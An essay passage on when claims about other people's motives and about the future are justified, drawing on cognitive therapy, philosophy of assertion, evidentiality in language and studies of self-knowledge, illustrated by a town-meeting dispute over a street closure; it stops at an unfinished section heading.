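# Claims about other people's motives and about the future: when they are justified, and whether speakers notice that they are guessing

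## What mind-reading and future-reading claims are

A mind-reading claim is a statement about what another person thinks, feels, wants or intends, made without that person's confirmation. A future-reading claim is a statement about what will happen, made as if the outcome were already known. Both are ordinary in conversation, and in arguments people often state them as plain fact. They cause trouble when someone mistakes a guess for knowledge. Philosophers, psychologists and forecasting researchers have each studied part of when and why this happens.

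At a town meeting on whether to close a street to cars, a resident who favours the closure might tell a man who has just spoken against it, "You only object because you own the car park, and without this plan the shops will be dead in two years." Her sentence joins a mind-reading claim about his motive to a future-reading claim about the shops. Both are flat assertions, meaning plain statements with no sign of how sure the speaker is or why. A hedge, such as "I think" or "it looks to me as if", would have marked them as guesses.

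### What the speaker saw and what she inferred

The speaker and everyone else in the room heard the man object, and she could check in the land register that he owns the car park. She is inferring that he objects because he owns it. By saying "only", she also infers that he has no other reason and, presumably, that he would drop the objection if he sold the car park. She also has to assume that he expects the closure to cost him money. He might expect it to make him money, since drivers who can no longer park on the street have to park somewhere else.

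The half about the shops contains no observation, though the speaker probably has one in mind, perhaps that four shops on the street closed last year. To get from that observation to "dead in two years", she must assume that the closures will continue at that rate or faster, and that the plan would stop them when nothing else would.

In *Language in Thought and Action* (1949), the semanticist S. I. Hayakawa reserved the word "report" for statements that people can verify and that leave out, as far as possible, the speaker's inferences and judgments. Inferences are easy to miss because a single modifier can contain one. Hayakawa later described a student who noticed this in a newspaper sentence saying that communist-led guerrillas had captured a village. The student realised that the capture was a report and "communist-led" was an inference. The word "only" adds an inference in the same way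 in the town meeting example.

Duncan Sabien (2023), in *Basics of Rationalist Discourse*, a guide to argument written for the online forum LessWrong, suggests that people confuse observation with inference because the step from one to the other is too quick and habitual to notice. A person looking at patches of shifting light simply sees a fish, and in the same way people think they directly observe that somebody is "being nice" or that a policy is "working". Sabien argues from reflection and offers no experiment, so this is a hypothesis about self-noticing (a speaker's recognising, unprompted, that a statement goes beyond the evidence) and not yet evidence about it. His examples are still useful. He replaces "that user is a dirty liar" with a count of the false things the user wrote, and adds that the last one came after the user had replied in a thread containing the correct information.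 The conclusion that the user lied on purpose is still an inference, but readers can now see what that inference is based on and dispute it.

He also separates the claim that certain behaviour often goes with certain beliefs from the claim that a particular person who behaved that way must hold them. Car-park owners may well oppose street closures more often than their neighbours do. That would be some evidence about the man at the meeting, but not enough to justify the word "only".

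### Mind reading and fortune telling in cognitive therapy

Cognitive therapy, the treatment for depression that the psychiatrist Aaron Beck developed in the 1960s, groups mind-reading and future-reading under one heading, arbitrary inference. Beck proposed that depressed people hold inaccurate beliefs about themselves, the world and the future, and that they maintain those beliefs through systematic errors of reasoning. Arbitrary inference was his name for one of these errors. *Arbitrary Inference*, a Psychology Tools handout for therapists, reproduces his definition, which is interpreting an event in a way that no factual evidence supports or that the evidence contradicts.

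The everyday names came from another psychiatrist, David Burns. His self-help book *Feeling Good* (1980) renamed arbitrary inference "jumping to conclusions" and divided it into "mind reading" and "the fortune teller error". *Definitions of Cognitive Distortions* (1980), a one-page list from the book, defines both. In mind reading, you "arbitrarily conclude that someone is reacting negatively to you" and do not check. In the fortune teller error, you expect things to turn out badly and "feel convinced that your prediction is an already-established fact". Beck's school has since adopted the names. *Cognitive Therapy of Depression* (Beck, Rush and colleagues, 2024) lists both under arbitrary inference, defining mind reading as assuming you know what someone else is thinking and fortune-telling as thinking you can predict the future.

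Burns illustrates both errors with one example. You leave a message for a friend, who does not call back. You conclude that the friend got the message and was not interested enough to reply, which is mind reading. You then predict that the friend would think you obnoxious if you called again, which is fortune telling, so you don't call. Three weeks later you learn that the message never arrived. All you had observed was that the friend did not call back, and your prediction kept you from making the second call that would have corrected the first mistake.

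A librarian whom Burns describes told herself during anxiety attacks that she was about to pass out or go crazy, though she had never done either. Beck's definition covers both the caller, who had too little evidence, and the librarian, who had plenty of evidence against her prediction.

Neither condition in that definition requires the conclusion to be false, so a person can jump to a conclusion and be right. Jumping to a conclusion may even make it come true. Burns warns that people who imagine hostility tend to withdraw or counterattack, and so create the quarrel they imagined. The speaker who accuses the car-park owner of greed in front of his neighbours may well make him less willing to compromise. If enough shopkeepers hear that the street is doomed, some will not renew their leases. So a claim that proves right was not necessarily justified when the speaker made it.

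The clinical concepts only partly fit public argument. In Burns's original account, mind reading is silent worry about what others think of oneself, and research still uses this narrow sense. *Relationships Among Cognitive Distortions, Forgiveness of Others, and Self-Forgiveness in Psychiatric Outpatients* (2026) used the Cognitive Distortions Scale with depressed patients. The scale treats mind reading as the tendency to assume, on limited evidence, that others think badly of oneself. Respondents rate themselves from "never" to "always", so the scale can detect only the habits they recognise in themselves.

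Burns later widened the definitions. *Negative Vs. Positive Distortions* (2014) counts any assumption about how other people think and feel as mind reading, so a husband who tells himself the marriage is going well while his wife is quietly fed up is also mind reading. Burns also widened future reading to include dogmatic predictions of good outcomes as well as bad ones. Psychology Tools notes that people who struggle with anger often make arbitrary inferences about hostile motives, such as "he is ignoring me to irritate me". In *Mindreading as a fallacy* (2023), FormerRedditor, a contributor to a website on logical fallacies, asked what to call the practice of claiming on weak evidence to know another person's motives, then using them to support an argument. FormerRedditor kept meeting this in debates and gave examples from both sides of the abortion debate, in which each side told the other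 that it secretly agreed and was "just" after something else.

### Why the two kinds belong together, and when they are reasonable

In both mind-reading and future-reading claims, the speaker infers something she cannot observe at that moment from something she has observed, but the grammar of the claim does not show that it is an inference. The two kinds of claim also overlap. What people will do depends on what they want, so a forecast about a town is partly a set of guesses about its residents' minds. Palomar College, in its advice to students, calls "I know the teacher is going to hate my report" a double jump, because the student is predicting somebody's thoughts about a report that does not yet exist.

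Mind-reading and future-reading claims differ in who could settle them. A person can ask the car-park owner about his reasons tonight. He is the best-placed witness, but he also has a stake in the answer. Nobody has yet seen what will happen to the shops, though in two years thousands of people may have.

Such claims are often reasonable, and some of them are true. Drivers have to guess what other drivers intend, and shopkeepers have to predict in October what people will buy in December. People do sometimes take a position because it benefits them financially. Sabien is strict about claims of this sort, but still holds that people sometimes lie and are sometimes wrong about their own minds, that outsiders occasionally see more clearly, and that a blanket ban on hypotheses about other minds would be "crippling". Beck and colleagues accept that distorted thoughts often have some truth behind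 them, and they regard the errors on their list as similar to the mental shortcuts of people who are not depressed.

The therapists' list doesn't show that guesses about minds and futures usually fail, because therapists see the guesses that have made someone ill. *Jumping to Conclusions*, a worksheet for patients from the Centre for Clinical Interventions, points out only that hunches are sometimes wrong. Experiments and forecasting records are needed to show how often.

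The therapists do provide a method for testing beliefs about other minds. Beck and colleagues describe a patient who decided that her friends no longer liked her because none had called for a few days. They would have her weigh the evidence for and against this belief, think of other explanations for the silence, and then ring a friend and suggest meeting. They also observe that most patients can separate what is likely from what is not if they think it through, but tend not to when they feel strong emotion. If that holds outside the clinic, people at a heated public meeting are probably less likely to make that distinction. We should therefore ask separately whether the speaker at the town meeting has evidence that justifies her claim, and whether she knows that it is the kind of claim that needs justifying.

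### Statements of fact, and three ways to be unverifiable

A statement of fact, as the term is used here, is one that is true or false depending on how things are, although in everyday speech a fact is always true. "There are forty shops on this street" is a statement of fact even if there are thirty-eight. The claim about the owner's motive is also a statement of fact, because he either has that motive or doesn't, and so is the forecast. "The street would be lovelier without cars" is a judgment of taste. An opponent who answers the remark about the car park with "that's just your opinion" is too lenient, because the speaker may be wrong.

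The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Jules Ayer* describes Ayer as the leading English representative of logical positivism because of his 1936 book, *Language, Truth, and Logic*. In it, he held that a sentence states a fact for a given person only if that person knows what observations would lead them to accept it as true or reject it as false. He concluded that a sentence that fails this test has no literal meaning unless it is true by definition. His distinctions help clarify the word "unverifiable" even if we set that conclusion aside. The word should always come with an account of who can't verify the claim and when.

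*Unverifiable by this speaker.* The resident cannot see the car park's accounts, so she cannot check whether the owner stands to lose money, but his accountant can. Hayakawa makes the same point about reports when he says that most of us cannot go to Evansville to see the remains of a road accident, but somebody could, so we can reasonably trust the newspaper's report.

A claim may be *unverifiable by anyone at present*. Ayer's example was the statement that there are mountains on the far side of the moon. No rocket could then take anyone to look, but he knew what looking would involve, so he called the statement verifiable in principle though not in practice. A Soviet probe photographed the far side in 1959. Similarly, if the council rejects the plan, nobody can verify the forecast about the shops tonight, but people will be able to check it in two years.

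*Unverifiable by anyone ever.* Suppose instead that the council adopts the plan. The forecast was about what would happen to the street without the plan, so nobody can ever check it. If the shops thrive, the speaker may take the credit, but the shops might have thrived anyway. A vague word can also make a forecast impossible to check. Unless someone settles how many empty shopfronts make a street "dead", no count of shopfronts in any year will show that she was wrong. She could fix this problem, unlike the first, with a one-sentence definition.

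Ayer distinguished two senses of "verify". Experience verifies a statement in the strong sense if it settles it conclusively, and in the weak sense if it makes it probable. He thought that only tautologies can be more than probable, so even "arsenic is poisonous" can be verified only in the weak sense. If a claim about a motive is unverifiable merely because nobody can prove it, then so is nearly everything else people say. In the weak sense, we could look for evidence about the owner's motive by checking whether he opposed closing streets before he bought the car park, and whether he objects to schemes on the other side of town. There is even evidence about the street that nobody will see, from similar towns that turned such plans down.

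### Believing, being confident, asserting

Believing something means taking it to be true. Confidence comes in degrees and can be expressed as a number. Asserting something means saying it aloud to others, and what people assert may not match what they believe or how confident they are.

Sabien distinguishes a best guess from a belief with an example. A bag holds 70 red marbles and 30 green ones, and someone must predict the colours of ten marbles drawn in a row. The best prediction is ten reds, because red is the likelier colour on every draw. But it would be foolish to believe that prediction, because ten reds in a row will come up less than 3% of the time (0.7^10 ≈ 0.028).

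Motives work the same way. If pressed, the speaker might say there is a 40% chance that the owner's main reason is the car park and a 20% chance that it is his worry about customers who cannot walk far, with the rest spread over reasons she has not thought of. The car park is her best guess, but by her own estimate it is more likely wrong than right. She has to pick one explanation to decide how to answer him, and she then states it as fact without mentioning how unsure she is.

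Vague hedges do not always show how likely the speaker thinks an outcome is. Sabien recalls a group that agreed there was "a very real chance" of some outcome, but separate interviews showed that one member meant 20% and another 80%. An offer to bet is more exact. Someone willing to risk five pounds to win one on the shops closing is claiming that the chance is at least five in six, or about 83%.

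Calibration is the match between a person's stated confidence and how often they are right. Of the claims that a well-calibrated person holds with 80% confidence, about 80% are true. Measuring calibration takes many claims, so nobody could judge the speaker's from one remark about one street. It also takes stated probabilities, which someone who makes only flat assertions doesn't give.

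## What it is to state a belief as a fact

When the resident at the town meeting says that the shops will be dead in two years, a neighbour can fairly ask, "How do you know?" The question would make no sense if she had said, "I wonder whether the shops will survive." A flat assertion puts the speaker under some obligation to her listeners, and philosophers have argued for decades about what that obligation is. Asserting, asking, promising and guessing are all speech acts, which are things people do by speaking. Many philosophers think each speech act has its own rule for when a person may perform it. Whether the resident did anything wrong by stating a guess as a fact depends on the rule for assertion.

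### The knowledge rule and its rivals

Timothy Williamson proposed the best-known rule for assertion in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000). *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), a book on what the words of AI systems mean, states it as "One must: assert p only if one knows p", where p can be any statement. Williamson takes the rule to be constitutive, meaning it is part of what asserting is. *Chatting with Bots* (2024), a paper on whether chatbots can make assertions, explains this with chess, which nobody can play unless its rules are in force. Someone who asserts what she doesn't know breaks the rule but has still asserted it, just as someone who makes a grammatical mistake in English is still speaking English.

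Williamson's main argument starts from a kind of sentence that the philosopher G. E. Moore made famous. It is very strange to say "It is raining, but I don't know that it is", yet the sentence is not a contradiction. It is true of most people whenever it rains in a town they are not thinking about. So the trouble must lie in asserting it, and the knowledge rule explains why. A speaker may assert the whole sentence only if she knows the whole sentence, and so knows both halves. She must then know that it is raining and also know that she doesn't know it. Nobody can know something false, so if she knows that she doesn't know it, she doesn't know it. Writing K for "the speaker knows that", the steps are:

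K(p and not-Kp) → Kp and K(not-Kp) → Kp and not-Kp

The last line is a contradiction. Nobody can ever be in a position to assert the sentence, even on days when it is true.

He also used the example of a lottery in which one ticket in a million has won but the organisers haven't yet announced which. If a friend tells you flatly, "Your ticket didn't win," you will assume he has inside information. If he then admits that he was only going by the odds, you will feel misled, even though he had only a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. If odds like that don't justify his flat statement, the resident's hunch about the car-park owner doesn't justify hers.

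Other philosophers think this is too strict. Jennifer Lackey argued in "Norms of Assertion" (2007) that people may assert what it is reasonable for them to believe. In one of her examples, a schoolteacher called Stella rejects evolution on religious grounds but knows that the scientific evidence favours it. She tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. She doesn't believe this, so she doesn't know it, but it seems the right thing for her to say. Matthew Weiner defended an even looser rule in "Must We Know What We Say?" (2005), under which an assertion only has to be true.

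Both rivals have more trouble explaining the odd sentences. "It is raining, but I don't know that it is" can be true, so the truth rule permits it. Weiner has to say it sounds odd because it is pointless to tell people something while admitting that they have no reason to rely on you. Lackey's rule should let a lottery ticket holder say "My ticket will lose, but I don't know that it will", since it seems she can reasonably believe both parts. But that sentence also sounds wrong. A defender of Lackey's rule can reply that long odds alone don't make it reasonable to believe outright that the ticket will lose.

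The difficult case for Williamson is a speaker who is wrong through no fault of her own. He describes someone who looks out of the window in winter and says that there is snow outside, when a film crew has covered the ground with white foam. Williamson answers that she has broken the knowledge rule, but reasonably, as a driver with a faulty speedometer can reasonably break the speed limit. Most of the remaining argument is about whether this answer describes such cases correctly or is just a way to keep a rule that is too strong.

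*Making AI Intelligible* reports no agreement on which rule is right, but the choice hardly matters for most claims about other people's minds. The resident's only evidence is the land register, which does not make it reasonable to believe that the owner has no other motive, so she breaks both Williamson's rule and Lackey's. She may have kept the truth rule by luck, but the owner is the only person in the room who can tell.

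### Are predictions an exception?

Predictions are harder to square with the knowledge rule, because people make them flatly all the time and few listeners object. Weiner based his case against the rule on them. In one example, Jack Aubrey, the naval captain in Patrick O'Brian's novels, tells his crew that the French will wait until nightfall to attack. He is relying on long experience and cannot know this, but none of the crew thinks he is wrong to say it. Weiner adds a case about the past, in which Sherlock Holmes arrives at a crime scene and says that Professor Moriarty is responsible before finding any evidence in the ordinary sense.

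Matthew Benton replied in "Assertion, Knowledge and Predictions" (2012) that predictions are not counterexamples to the rule that people should assert only what they know. By Moore's test, "It will rain tomorrow, but I don't know that it will" sounds about as bad as "It is raining, but I don't know that it is." "I predict that it will rain tomorrow, but I don't know that it will" sounds fine. So speakers can use "I predict" to avoid claiming knowledge, and when they leave it out, listeners can hold them to the usual standard of knowledge.

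If that is right, predicting is a different speech act from asserting and needs its own rule. *Assertion and Belief* (2026), a study of how language models handle Moore's sentences, makes the general point that different speech acts commit a speaker in different ways. A person reading aloud has only to say what is printed, whatever she believes, while guessing and promising carry other commitments. In "Iffy Predictions and Proper Expectations" (2014), Benton and John Turri deny that a prediction is just a statement about the future. Roughly, their rule is that you may predict what you may properly expect.

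Fabrizio Cariani, in "On Predicting" (2020), accepts that predictions have their own rule and adds that the discovery must lie in the future, though the event itself may be past. A historian can predict that a sealed archive will show that a minister took bribes in 1950. By this account Holmes is predicting too, since he expects tonight's inquiries to confirm what he says about last night. The resident might likewise defend "You only object because you own the car park" as a prediction of what the man's emails would show if anyone read them. But she expects nobody to read them, so it is hard to see what discovery she is predicting.

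Cariani's *The Modal Future* (2021) and his earlier work with Paolo Santorio suggest that "will" does not mean "will probably", so flat forecasts can't be excused on that ground. On their account, "will" is a word about possibilities, like "must" and "may", but it picks out a single possibility, the course that events actually take. A speaker can therefore be 60% sure that the shops will close, but if she says they will and they stay open, what she said was false. "The shops will probably close" could still have been a sensible thing to say. The resident left out "probably", and listeners have no grounds for adding it.

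Dilip Ninan's "Assertion, Evidence, and the Future" (2022) describes a puzzle which suggests that people nonetheless need less evidence to state a prediction as fact than to state a past event as fact. Suppose Ana's brother takes the 8.10 train every working day. On Monday she can say, "He will be on the 8.10 tomorrow." At nine on Tuesday, having heard nothing more, she would say "He must have been on the 8.10" but not "He was on the 8.10", although her evidence is the same. Ninan considers several explanations and defends the view that Ana knew on Monday that her brother would be on the train, and lost that knowledge merely because time passed.

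The resident's claim about the shops is a forecast, like the claim about the train on Monday. The owner's motive already exists, like the train on Tuesday, and someone who states it plainly normally implies that they have better evidence than a general expectation about car-park owners. So, whatever the right explanation, a claim about someone's motive may need better evidence than a forecast does to be stated flatly.

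I think Benton's tests show that people hold a bare "will" to much the same standard as other flat statements, but accept it when everyone can see it is a forecast. Aubrey's crew know that he can't see into the French captain's head. A pundit's viewers know, or should know, that he hasn't seen the election result. At a public meeting, it is less clear that the resident is making a forecast, because she might have seen a survey of the shopkeepers' accounts. She could easily say "I expect" instead. Some forecasts may satisfy even the strict rule, since *Knowledge from Probability* (Goodman, 2021) analyzes knowledge in a way that lets people know some things about the future.

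Theories that treat assertion as a commitment suit predictions better. In the version in *Making AI Intelligible*, the speaker commits to withdrawing the statement if it turns out to be untrue, as Aubrey can at dusk. *Chatting with Bots* describes a related view from Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn, who hold that only agents whom others can sanction for breaking the rules of assertion can assert anything. The resident's forecast fits neither view well, because nobody can check it once the council adopts her plan. She will therefore never have to withdraw it, and nobody will have grounds to penalise her.

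### Languages that mark the difference

English speakers can state something without indicating how they know it, which is harder in some languages. A Japanese speaker who feels cold says *samui*, but she would not ordinarily say *kare wa samui*, "he is cold", of someone else. She would say *samugatte iru*, that he is showing signs of being cold, or *samui rashii*, that he seems to be. The same goes for sadness and for wanting things. She can use the plain form to ask a companion "*Samui?*", "Are you cold?", although she could not use it to tell him that he is cold. The linguist S.-Y. Kuroda, who analysed the restriction in 1973, noticed that it does not apply to storytellers. A narrator can write in the plain form that Mary was sad when she heard the temple bell, presumably because readers won't ask how the narrator knows.

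The restriction covers feelings, sensations and desires, but not reasons. A Japanese resident could say, without breaking any rule of grammar, that a man objects because he owns a car park. So the rule applies where outsiders are most likely to take a person's word anyway, and not to the reasons that people argue about in meetings.

Some other languages mark the source of information in their grammar, which linguists call evidentiality. In *Evidentiality* (2004), Alexandra Aikhenvald estimated that about a quarter of the world's languages do this. In Turkish, *geldi* and *gelmiş* both mean "he came", but *geldi* suggests that the speaker saw it, while *gelmiş* indicates that the speaker heard about it or inferred it from signs such as a coat in the hall. Quechua, spoken in the Andes, has endings for direct knowledge, hearsay and conjecture. Tuyuca, spoken in the Colombian and Brazilian Amazon,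 has five. A Tuyuca speaker who reports that a man played football chooses an ending to show whether she saw him play, heard him playing, saw traces of the game, was told about it, or is making a reasonable assumption.

The grammar of such languages doesn't by itself show that their speakers are better at keeping guesses apart from facts. An ending that people use in every sentence may become as automatic as the English past tense, and a speaker can pick the wrong one by mistake or on purpose. The endings also mark where a belief came from, not how sure the speaker is. She can be more certain of what a trusted friend told her than of what she saw herself in bad light.

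English speakers can adjust how strongly they assert something by inserting a phrase into the sentence. Koev, in *Parentheticality, assertion strength, and discourse*, compares "Jill said that the dean flirted with the secretary" with "The dean, Jill said, flirted with the secretary." In the second, the speaker herself claims that the dean flirted with the secretary, and citing Jill as her evidence adjusts the strength of that claim. Similarly, in "The shops will be dead in two years, I think," the speaker is still talking about the shops, but "I think" removes the suggestion that she knows.

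### The dispute over "I think"

Some people doubt that those two words are useful. One of the clearest arguments about them took place on LessWrong, in comments under a post about spirituality. In *G Gordon Worley III's Shortform*, Worley had written that many readers who say they have no spiritual experiences do have them: "I don't think you're not having it, you just don't realize". Duncan Sabien, who later wrote a guide to discourse, objected that Worley was claiming to know other people's minds better than they do. He allowed that such claims are sometimes true, but he wanted anyone making one to give the observations behind it, explain how people could be blind to their own experience, and say what would change their mind.

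Worley read Sabien's comments as an attempt to enforce a rule. When Sabien denied it, Worley answered that he could now explain Sabien's behaviour better than Sabien could. Sabien called this way of treating people morally abhorrent. Vladimir Nesov, another contributor, replied that a mistake about what somebody thinks is a factual error, and asked how it could be a moral one. He added that a rule against declaring beliefs about someone's mind is very different from a rule against having them.

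Sabien accepted the distinction. He would not object if a speaker began with "I think", made a claim about other people that those people denied, and admitted that he might be unable to justify it. Such a statement was "self-aware about being a belief that may or may not match reality". Sabien conceded that Worley's post had contained the word "think" and that he could have given it perhaps 20% more credit. He could also have noted that the word covers only half of the sentence, since "You just don't realize" has no hedge.

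Nesov held that distinguishing "I think X" from "it's true that X" is a bad habit. He argued that if you don't endorse a thought, you shouldn't call it a belief. "If you do endorse it, then 'I think X' does mean 'X'." Even if you can't say why you believe it, it is still a claim about the world, and only the arguments for it should affect how others treat it.

The best argument for Nesov's view is that a hedge can hide how unsure the speaker is. Someone who says comfortably "I believe our side will win" but hesitates over "our side will win" has learned something about how sure he is. The hedge also does little to soften an accusation. Someone who is told "I think you're only here for the money" will still take it as a claim about his motive. But "I think" doesn't always express doubt. A speaker may be completely confident when he says "I think it was a mistake to cut down that tree", and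 add "I think" only because the listener cut it down.

The hardest case for him comes from "Belief is Weak" (2016), in which John Hawthorne, Daniel Rothschild and Levi Spectre argue that "think" and "believe" ordinarily express a weak attitude. A speaker can normally say "I think it's raining, but I'm not sure" but not "It's raining, but I'm not sure that it is", so "I think it's raining" and "It's raining" must differ in meaning. They also observe that people can think the favourite will win a race when its chance is below one half. On this view, the resident who gives the car park a 40% chance of being the man's main reason, more than she gives any other, can truthfully say "I think it's the car park" because it is her best guess. If she said "It's the car park", she would be making a much stronger claim, which is probably false by her own estimate.

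Clarke (2022), in *Strong Belief is Ordinary*, objects that a finding about the words "believe" and "think" doesn't settle what belief is. He argues that steps are missing between the weakness of the ordinary words and the conclusion that a stronger, outright kind of belief is only a theorist's invention. If he is right, Nesov can still say that there is a state of settled belief in which a person would be willing to drop the hedge. But this helps him only with listeners who know that the speaker is in that state, because people who are guessing use the same two words.

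Sabien's hardest case was one of his own remarks. He wrote that Worley wasn't bothering to justify his claims, and added in brackets "I believe as a cover for not being able to". Zack M. Davis, a contributor who had already defended reporting one's models of other people's minds, pointed out that this too was a claim about a mind, and that Sabien's only evidence was the absence of a justification. Adding "I believe" had not made the remark more careful. Sabien answered that if he could rewrite it, he would call it a hypothesis that came from "gut-level systems" and was wrong until proven right. This description, which he gave only after Davis's comment, is much more informative than "I believe" because readers learn where the idea came from and how little weight to put on it.

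Davis's own rule was to decide he knew someone's mind better than they did "when and only when it is in fact the case". This is hard to fault as a standard for belief, but as a guide to what to say it doesn't help the people who most need it, who are mistaken and feel certain they are right.

Worley had a third position, that the hedge is redundant. He argued that nobody has direct access to reality, so everything he says is a statement about his beliefs and there is no point in repeating "I think". But he also said he used it when he was "pretty uncertain" and wanted to make that clear. So even for him the words indicate how sure he is, and readers lose that information when he leaves them out. He granted that this might be a failure of communication, and thought that in person his tone of voice conveyed how sure he was.

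Another participant asked what kind of authority a speaker is claiming. Most people think no less of a doctor who names a condition and says the reasons would take too long to explain, because they accept that medicine takes years to learn. The participant suggested that there is a large difference between announcing, as a considered medical opinion, that everyone has spirituality and saying that you think everyone does, but that you can't justify it and people should take it with a grain of salt. This seems to me the most useful remark in the thread. The speaker might be equally sure in both cases, but in the second the speaker asks the listener to take less on trust. "I think" by itself is usually too short to do that.

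### Statements that may not be reports

Someone who says "the shops will be dead in two years" may be doing something other than trying to say something accurate about the shops, such as showing which side she is on. The argument so far rests on the assumption that she is trying to be accurate. Vesga, Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo (2025), in *Evidence for Multiple Kinds of Belief in Theory of Mind*, tested whether ordinary people draw this distinction when they think about others. They contrasted "epistemic" beliefs, which serve to represent the world accurately, with beliefs that serve other purposes such as loyalty, faith or identity.

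In their first study, 383 American adults each read a short story about someone with a belief. In one, Adam hears a rumour that his old friend John stole money from a charity. Some participants read that Adam doubted it because it didn't fit what he knew of John, and that he would accept strong evidence. Others read that he doubted it because he wanted to be a loyal friend, and that even strong evidence would hardly move him. The participants then chose how to describe Adam. When a belief rested on loyalty or a similar motive, the odds of choosing "believes" rather than "thinks" were about 2.4 times as high, and the odds of rejecting a description in percentages were about 1.7 times as high. Participants rated the characters as about equally certain in both versions, so the difference in wording did not just reflect how confident the characters seemed.

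In the second study, 723 people instead inferred what a speaker was like from how he stated a belief. Alex tells a survey company, "There is alien life on earth." Blaine says, "There's a 98% chance that there is alien life on earth." Participants rated which man was more likely to change his mind if shown contrary evidence, which had followed the evidence, and which cared more about accuracy, on a scale from −3 (definitely Alex) to 3 (definitely Blaine). After adjusting for how certain each man seemed, the averages were 1.3, 1.7 and 1.4, clearly favouring Blaine. In a separate comparison, participants also favoured a man who said "I think" over one who said "I believe", though by only 0.4 on accuracy.

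That last result matters for the LessWrong dispute, where both sides treated "I think" and "I believe" as the same hedge. People in the study judged the man who said "I believe" to be more certain than the man who said "I think". The study did not compare "I think X" with plain "X", so it doesn't show whether Nesov or Sabien is right.

The design also pushed people towards an answer. Each question told them that one of the men followed the evidence and the other his values, and they had only the wording to go on. The result shows which way a flat statement sways people when they have to choose, but not that someone who hears one on its own suspects that it isn't a report. Most listeners at the town meeting probably took the resident to be forecasting.

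In their third study, Vesga and colleagues asked participants what they expected believers to do. Some actions pay off only if the belief is true, such as betting $1,000 anonymously that the San Francisco 49ers will win the Super Bowl. Others work as signals whether or not the belief is true, such as posting on Facebook that the team will win. Participants made different predictions depending on how the person had expressed the belief.

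The council can apply the same contrast to the resident. If she would put up a poster about the dying street but would not bet on it in private, her forecast was probably at least partly a declaration of support, and she may hear the ordinary question "How do you know?" as hostile. But an opponent who tells her that she doesn't really believe it and is only showing loyalty to her side is making a claim about her mind, and he needs evidence for it just as she needed evidence about the car park.

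## Arguing from someone's motives

"You only object because you own the car park" is an unfinished argument. The resident leaves the people in the hall to draw the conclusion, which is that they can disregard what the man has just told them. Written out, the argument has three steps:

1. You have motive M.
2. M is why you say p.
3. So p is false, or your word for it is worthless.

At the town meeting, M is the wish to protect the car park's takings. Suppose p is the man's claim that closing the street would shut out older customers who cannot walk far. He will probably answer that he doesn't care about the takings, and the two of them will then argue about step 1, although the other two steps are usually weaker.

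### Does he have the motive?

The resident knows from the land register that he owns the car park, but she has to infer what he wants. Everyone has to infer what other people think and feel, and philosophers call the question of how anyone can know such things from behaviour alone, or even know that others have minds, the problem of other minds. John Stuart Mill answered by analogy. A person knows that in his own case pain comes between an injury and a cry, so when he sees someone else hurt and crying, he concludes that the other person is in pain too. Critics object that he is generalising from one case. Robert Pargetter, in "The Scientific Inference to Other Minds" (1984), preferred an inference to the best explanation. On this view, people are justified in believing in other minds, as physicists are in believing in particles nobody has seen, because the hypothesis explains what they observe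 better than any rival does.

That is a strong argument that the man has a mind, because no other explanation comes close to accounting for how he waited his turn and then made a speech about parking. It is a much weaker argument about his motive, because the rival explanations are good. He may worry about his older customers, distrust the council, or dislike change. To choose between these explanations, the resident needs a fact that one of them predicts and the others don't. For example, if he is protecting his income, he should lose interest in parking once the council offers to compensate him.

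A speaker does not have to study his own behaviour to find out what he thinks. In "First Person Authority" (1984), Donald Davidson tried to explain why listeners presume that people are right about their own beliefs, wants and intentions, but not about other people's. He traced the difference to language. To learn from a speaker's words what he believes, a listener has to make a difficult inference about what he means by them, using his other remarks and whatever else she knows about him. The speaker doesn't have to interpret himself in this way. He could hardly be generally wrong about what he means, because the meaning of his words depends largely on how he regularly uses them. He can still be wrong now and then, which Davidson counted among the reasons why first-person authority is not infallible.

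Critics have pointed out that Davidson assumes from the start that speaker and listener both know that the speaker holds a certain sentence true. He therefore explains why the speaker knows better than the listener which belief the sentence expresses, but not how the speaker knows that he holds it. Even a complete explanation of how people know their own beliefs would not show that the man at the meeting knows why he objects. He has authority when he says "I'm worried about my older customers", because he is reporting a state of mind. But when he adds "That is why I object", he is making a claim about what caused his objection, and there is evidence that people are often poor judges of such causes in their own case.

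The best-known evidence comes from Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977). They asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. About 40% chose the pair on the far right, and only about 12% chose the pair on the far left. When asked for their reasons, none mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. In another experiment, students read a job applicant's file and then reported how much certain details, such as her looks or her having spilled coffee, had affected their opinion of her. Other students, who had not read the file, guessed how much such details would affect them. The reports and the guesses agreed closely, but for most of the judgments neither matched the details' actual effects. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explaining their own judgments often apply the same common-sense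 theories that an outsider would.

They granted that a person knows his own sensations, feelings and plans better than observers do. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that the tests were unfair, because each shopper saw one row of stockings once and the effect of position shows up only when someone compares many shoppers. A car park owner who has argued about a street plan with his family for weeks is also better placed to know his reasons than someone who picked up a pair of stockings a minute ago, though these experiments don't show how much better.

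The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel is more pessimistic and doubts even people's reports of what they currently feel. In "The Unreliability of Naive Introspection" (2008), he describes his wife telling him that he seems angry about having to do the dishes. He sincerely looks for the anger and still thinks he isn't angry. He concludes that he is wrong, because she can judge his anger from his face better than he can by introspection. The example is persuasive, but it depends on his accepting her judgment. If he had trusted his own introspection, he could have described the same exchange as his wife misreading his face.

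To do better than that, a researcher needs an independent way of finding out who was right. Simine Vazire had one in "Who Knows What About a Person?" (2010). Her 165 participants rated their own personalities, and friends and near-strangers rated them too. She then gave the participants laboratory tests and checked which ratings best predicted the results. The participants were the best judges of their own anxiety, their friends were the best judges of their intelligence and creativity, and everyone judged how outgoing they were about equally well. Vazire had expected this pattern, because people know their own hidden states best, but vanity distorts their view of themselves on qualities that everybody would like to have.

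Greed is hidden and embarrassing, so on Vazire's account the man has better access to it than others do but more reason to misjudge it. The outsiders in her study judged best when they were friends, and the resident is not the man's friend. Vazire also measured lasting traits, and someone who knows that a man is generally stingy still doesn't know why he stood up tonight.

When the man tells the resident, "You can't know my mind," he is partly right. His word is usually better evidence of his motive than a stranger's guess, since strangers often guess wrong. If she wants to contradict him, she should give the meeting an observation that counts against his denial. But he has not shown that she is mistaken, or that nobody could have good evidence about him. First-person authority doesn't guarantee honesty, since he may know his motive and be hiding it.

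### Is the motive why he says it?

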